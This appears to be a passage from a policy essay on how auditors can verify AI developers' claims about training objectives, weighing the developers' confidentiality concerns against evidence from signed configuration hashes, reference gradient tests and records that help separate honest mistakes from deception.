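| List of runs behind the released model | Each run starts from the weights that the previous one produced | The list has a gap |

An auditor needs to check every grader input to support a developer's claim that the grader never saw the model's reasoning, though one input containing reasoning is enough to refute it. Suppose the code that removes reasoning fails on 0.5% of responses because they lack the marker that ends the reasoning. An auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen grader inputs has a 39% chance of seeing a failure, and needs to read about 600 for a 95% chance. Even if all 600 are clean, the failure rate could still be close to 0.5%, or 50,000 responses in a run of 10 million. A program that searches every input would find these failures if the developer kept the logs. In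 Google's small training run, the penalty reached the model's reasoning by accident, so such failures can happen in practice.

### The developers' case against disclosure

Developers have good reasons not to publish these records. A configuration file can reveal a learning-rate schedule, data mix or reward design that took months of experiments to find, and a competitor could copy it in a day. For this reason, the three state laws allow redactions that protect trade secrets. They also allow redactions for cybersecurity, because a thief could steal code or weights through anyone who has access to them. The EU regulation lets the Commission require a provider to switch off logs that would track the Commission's own access, even though developers rely on such logs to detect intruders.

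The storage and extra training time required are also a serious objection. Stored as 32-bit numbers, a trillion-parameter model's weights and Adam running averages take 12 TB, so 200 checkpoints would take 2,400 TB. Making a run exactly repeatable also slows it down.

These are strong arguments against publishing the material, but weaker arguments against letting an auditor inspect it. Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to review material on the company's premises. This protects secrets, but the auditor then has to trust that the developer's computers show the real files and run the tests correctly.

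An auditor can also run a small reference test, comparing gradients from independent code for the stated loss with those from one step of the developer's program, on a small model and public data. The developer has to disclose only the size of the difference. But the test does not show that the same program trained the released model.

Signed configuration records can provide that link. When a run starts, the software computes a hash of the code, settings, library versions and data list, and the developer deposits the signed hash with an outside party. This takes almost no effort and reveals nothing about the training recipe.

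The signed hash has to cover the code and libraries as well as the settings, because two runs with the same settings file but different library versions can train on different objectives. The 2024 fix to Hugging Face's Transformers library, for example, changed how much each token counts in the loss. The hash only identifies the files the developer registered, so an auditor needs a test or replay to find out what they compute. The list of runs must also lead without gaps to the released weights, because a developer could leave some runs unregistered.

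### Honest mistakes and deception

An honest developer can easily publish a false statement about its objective. For example, a researcher might write "mean loss per token" in a design document, while an engineer uses a library that averages the mean of each micro-batch. If the staff who write the public report copy the formula from the design document, the report will describe the stated objective accurately but be wrong about the effective one. A later library update or a new micro-batch size can also make a true statement false.

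All three state laws exempt a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed its statement but never tested it might still fail the second condition. The statutes do not specify how much testing is enough, but a reference test that takes minutes would be useful evidence of reasonable care. It would be hard for a developer to claim good faith if it found the error and left the statement uncorrected. Many mistakes about a loss would fall outside these laws, because the bans cover only statements about catastrophic risk and the developer's risk framework.

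An auditor cannot tell a mistake from a lie by comparing gradients, because the same wrong code gives the same numbers whatever its author intended. Evidence of intent has to come from other records. An honest mistake is more likely if the same fault exists in a public library, if it made the model worse, or if internal documents repeat the same false description. Deception is more likely if internal documents describe the real objective correctly, if logs are missing only for the runs in question, or if someone changed the code shortly before an inspection.

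An auditor should therefore report the mismatch and the evidence about intent as separate findings. The Illinois law allows both, since the audit report must describe each material deviation from the law's requirements and the reason for it.
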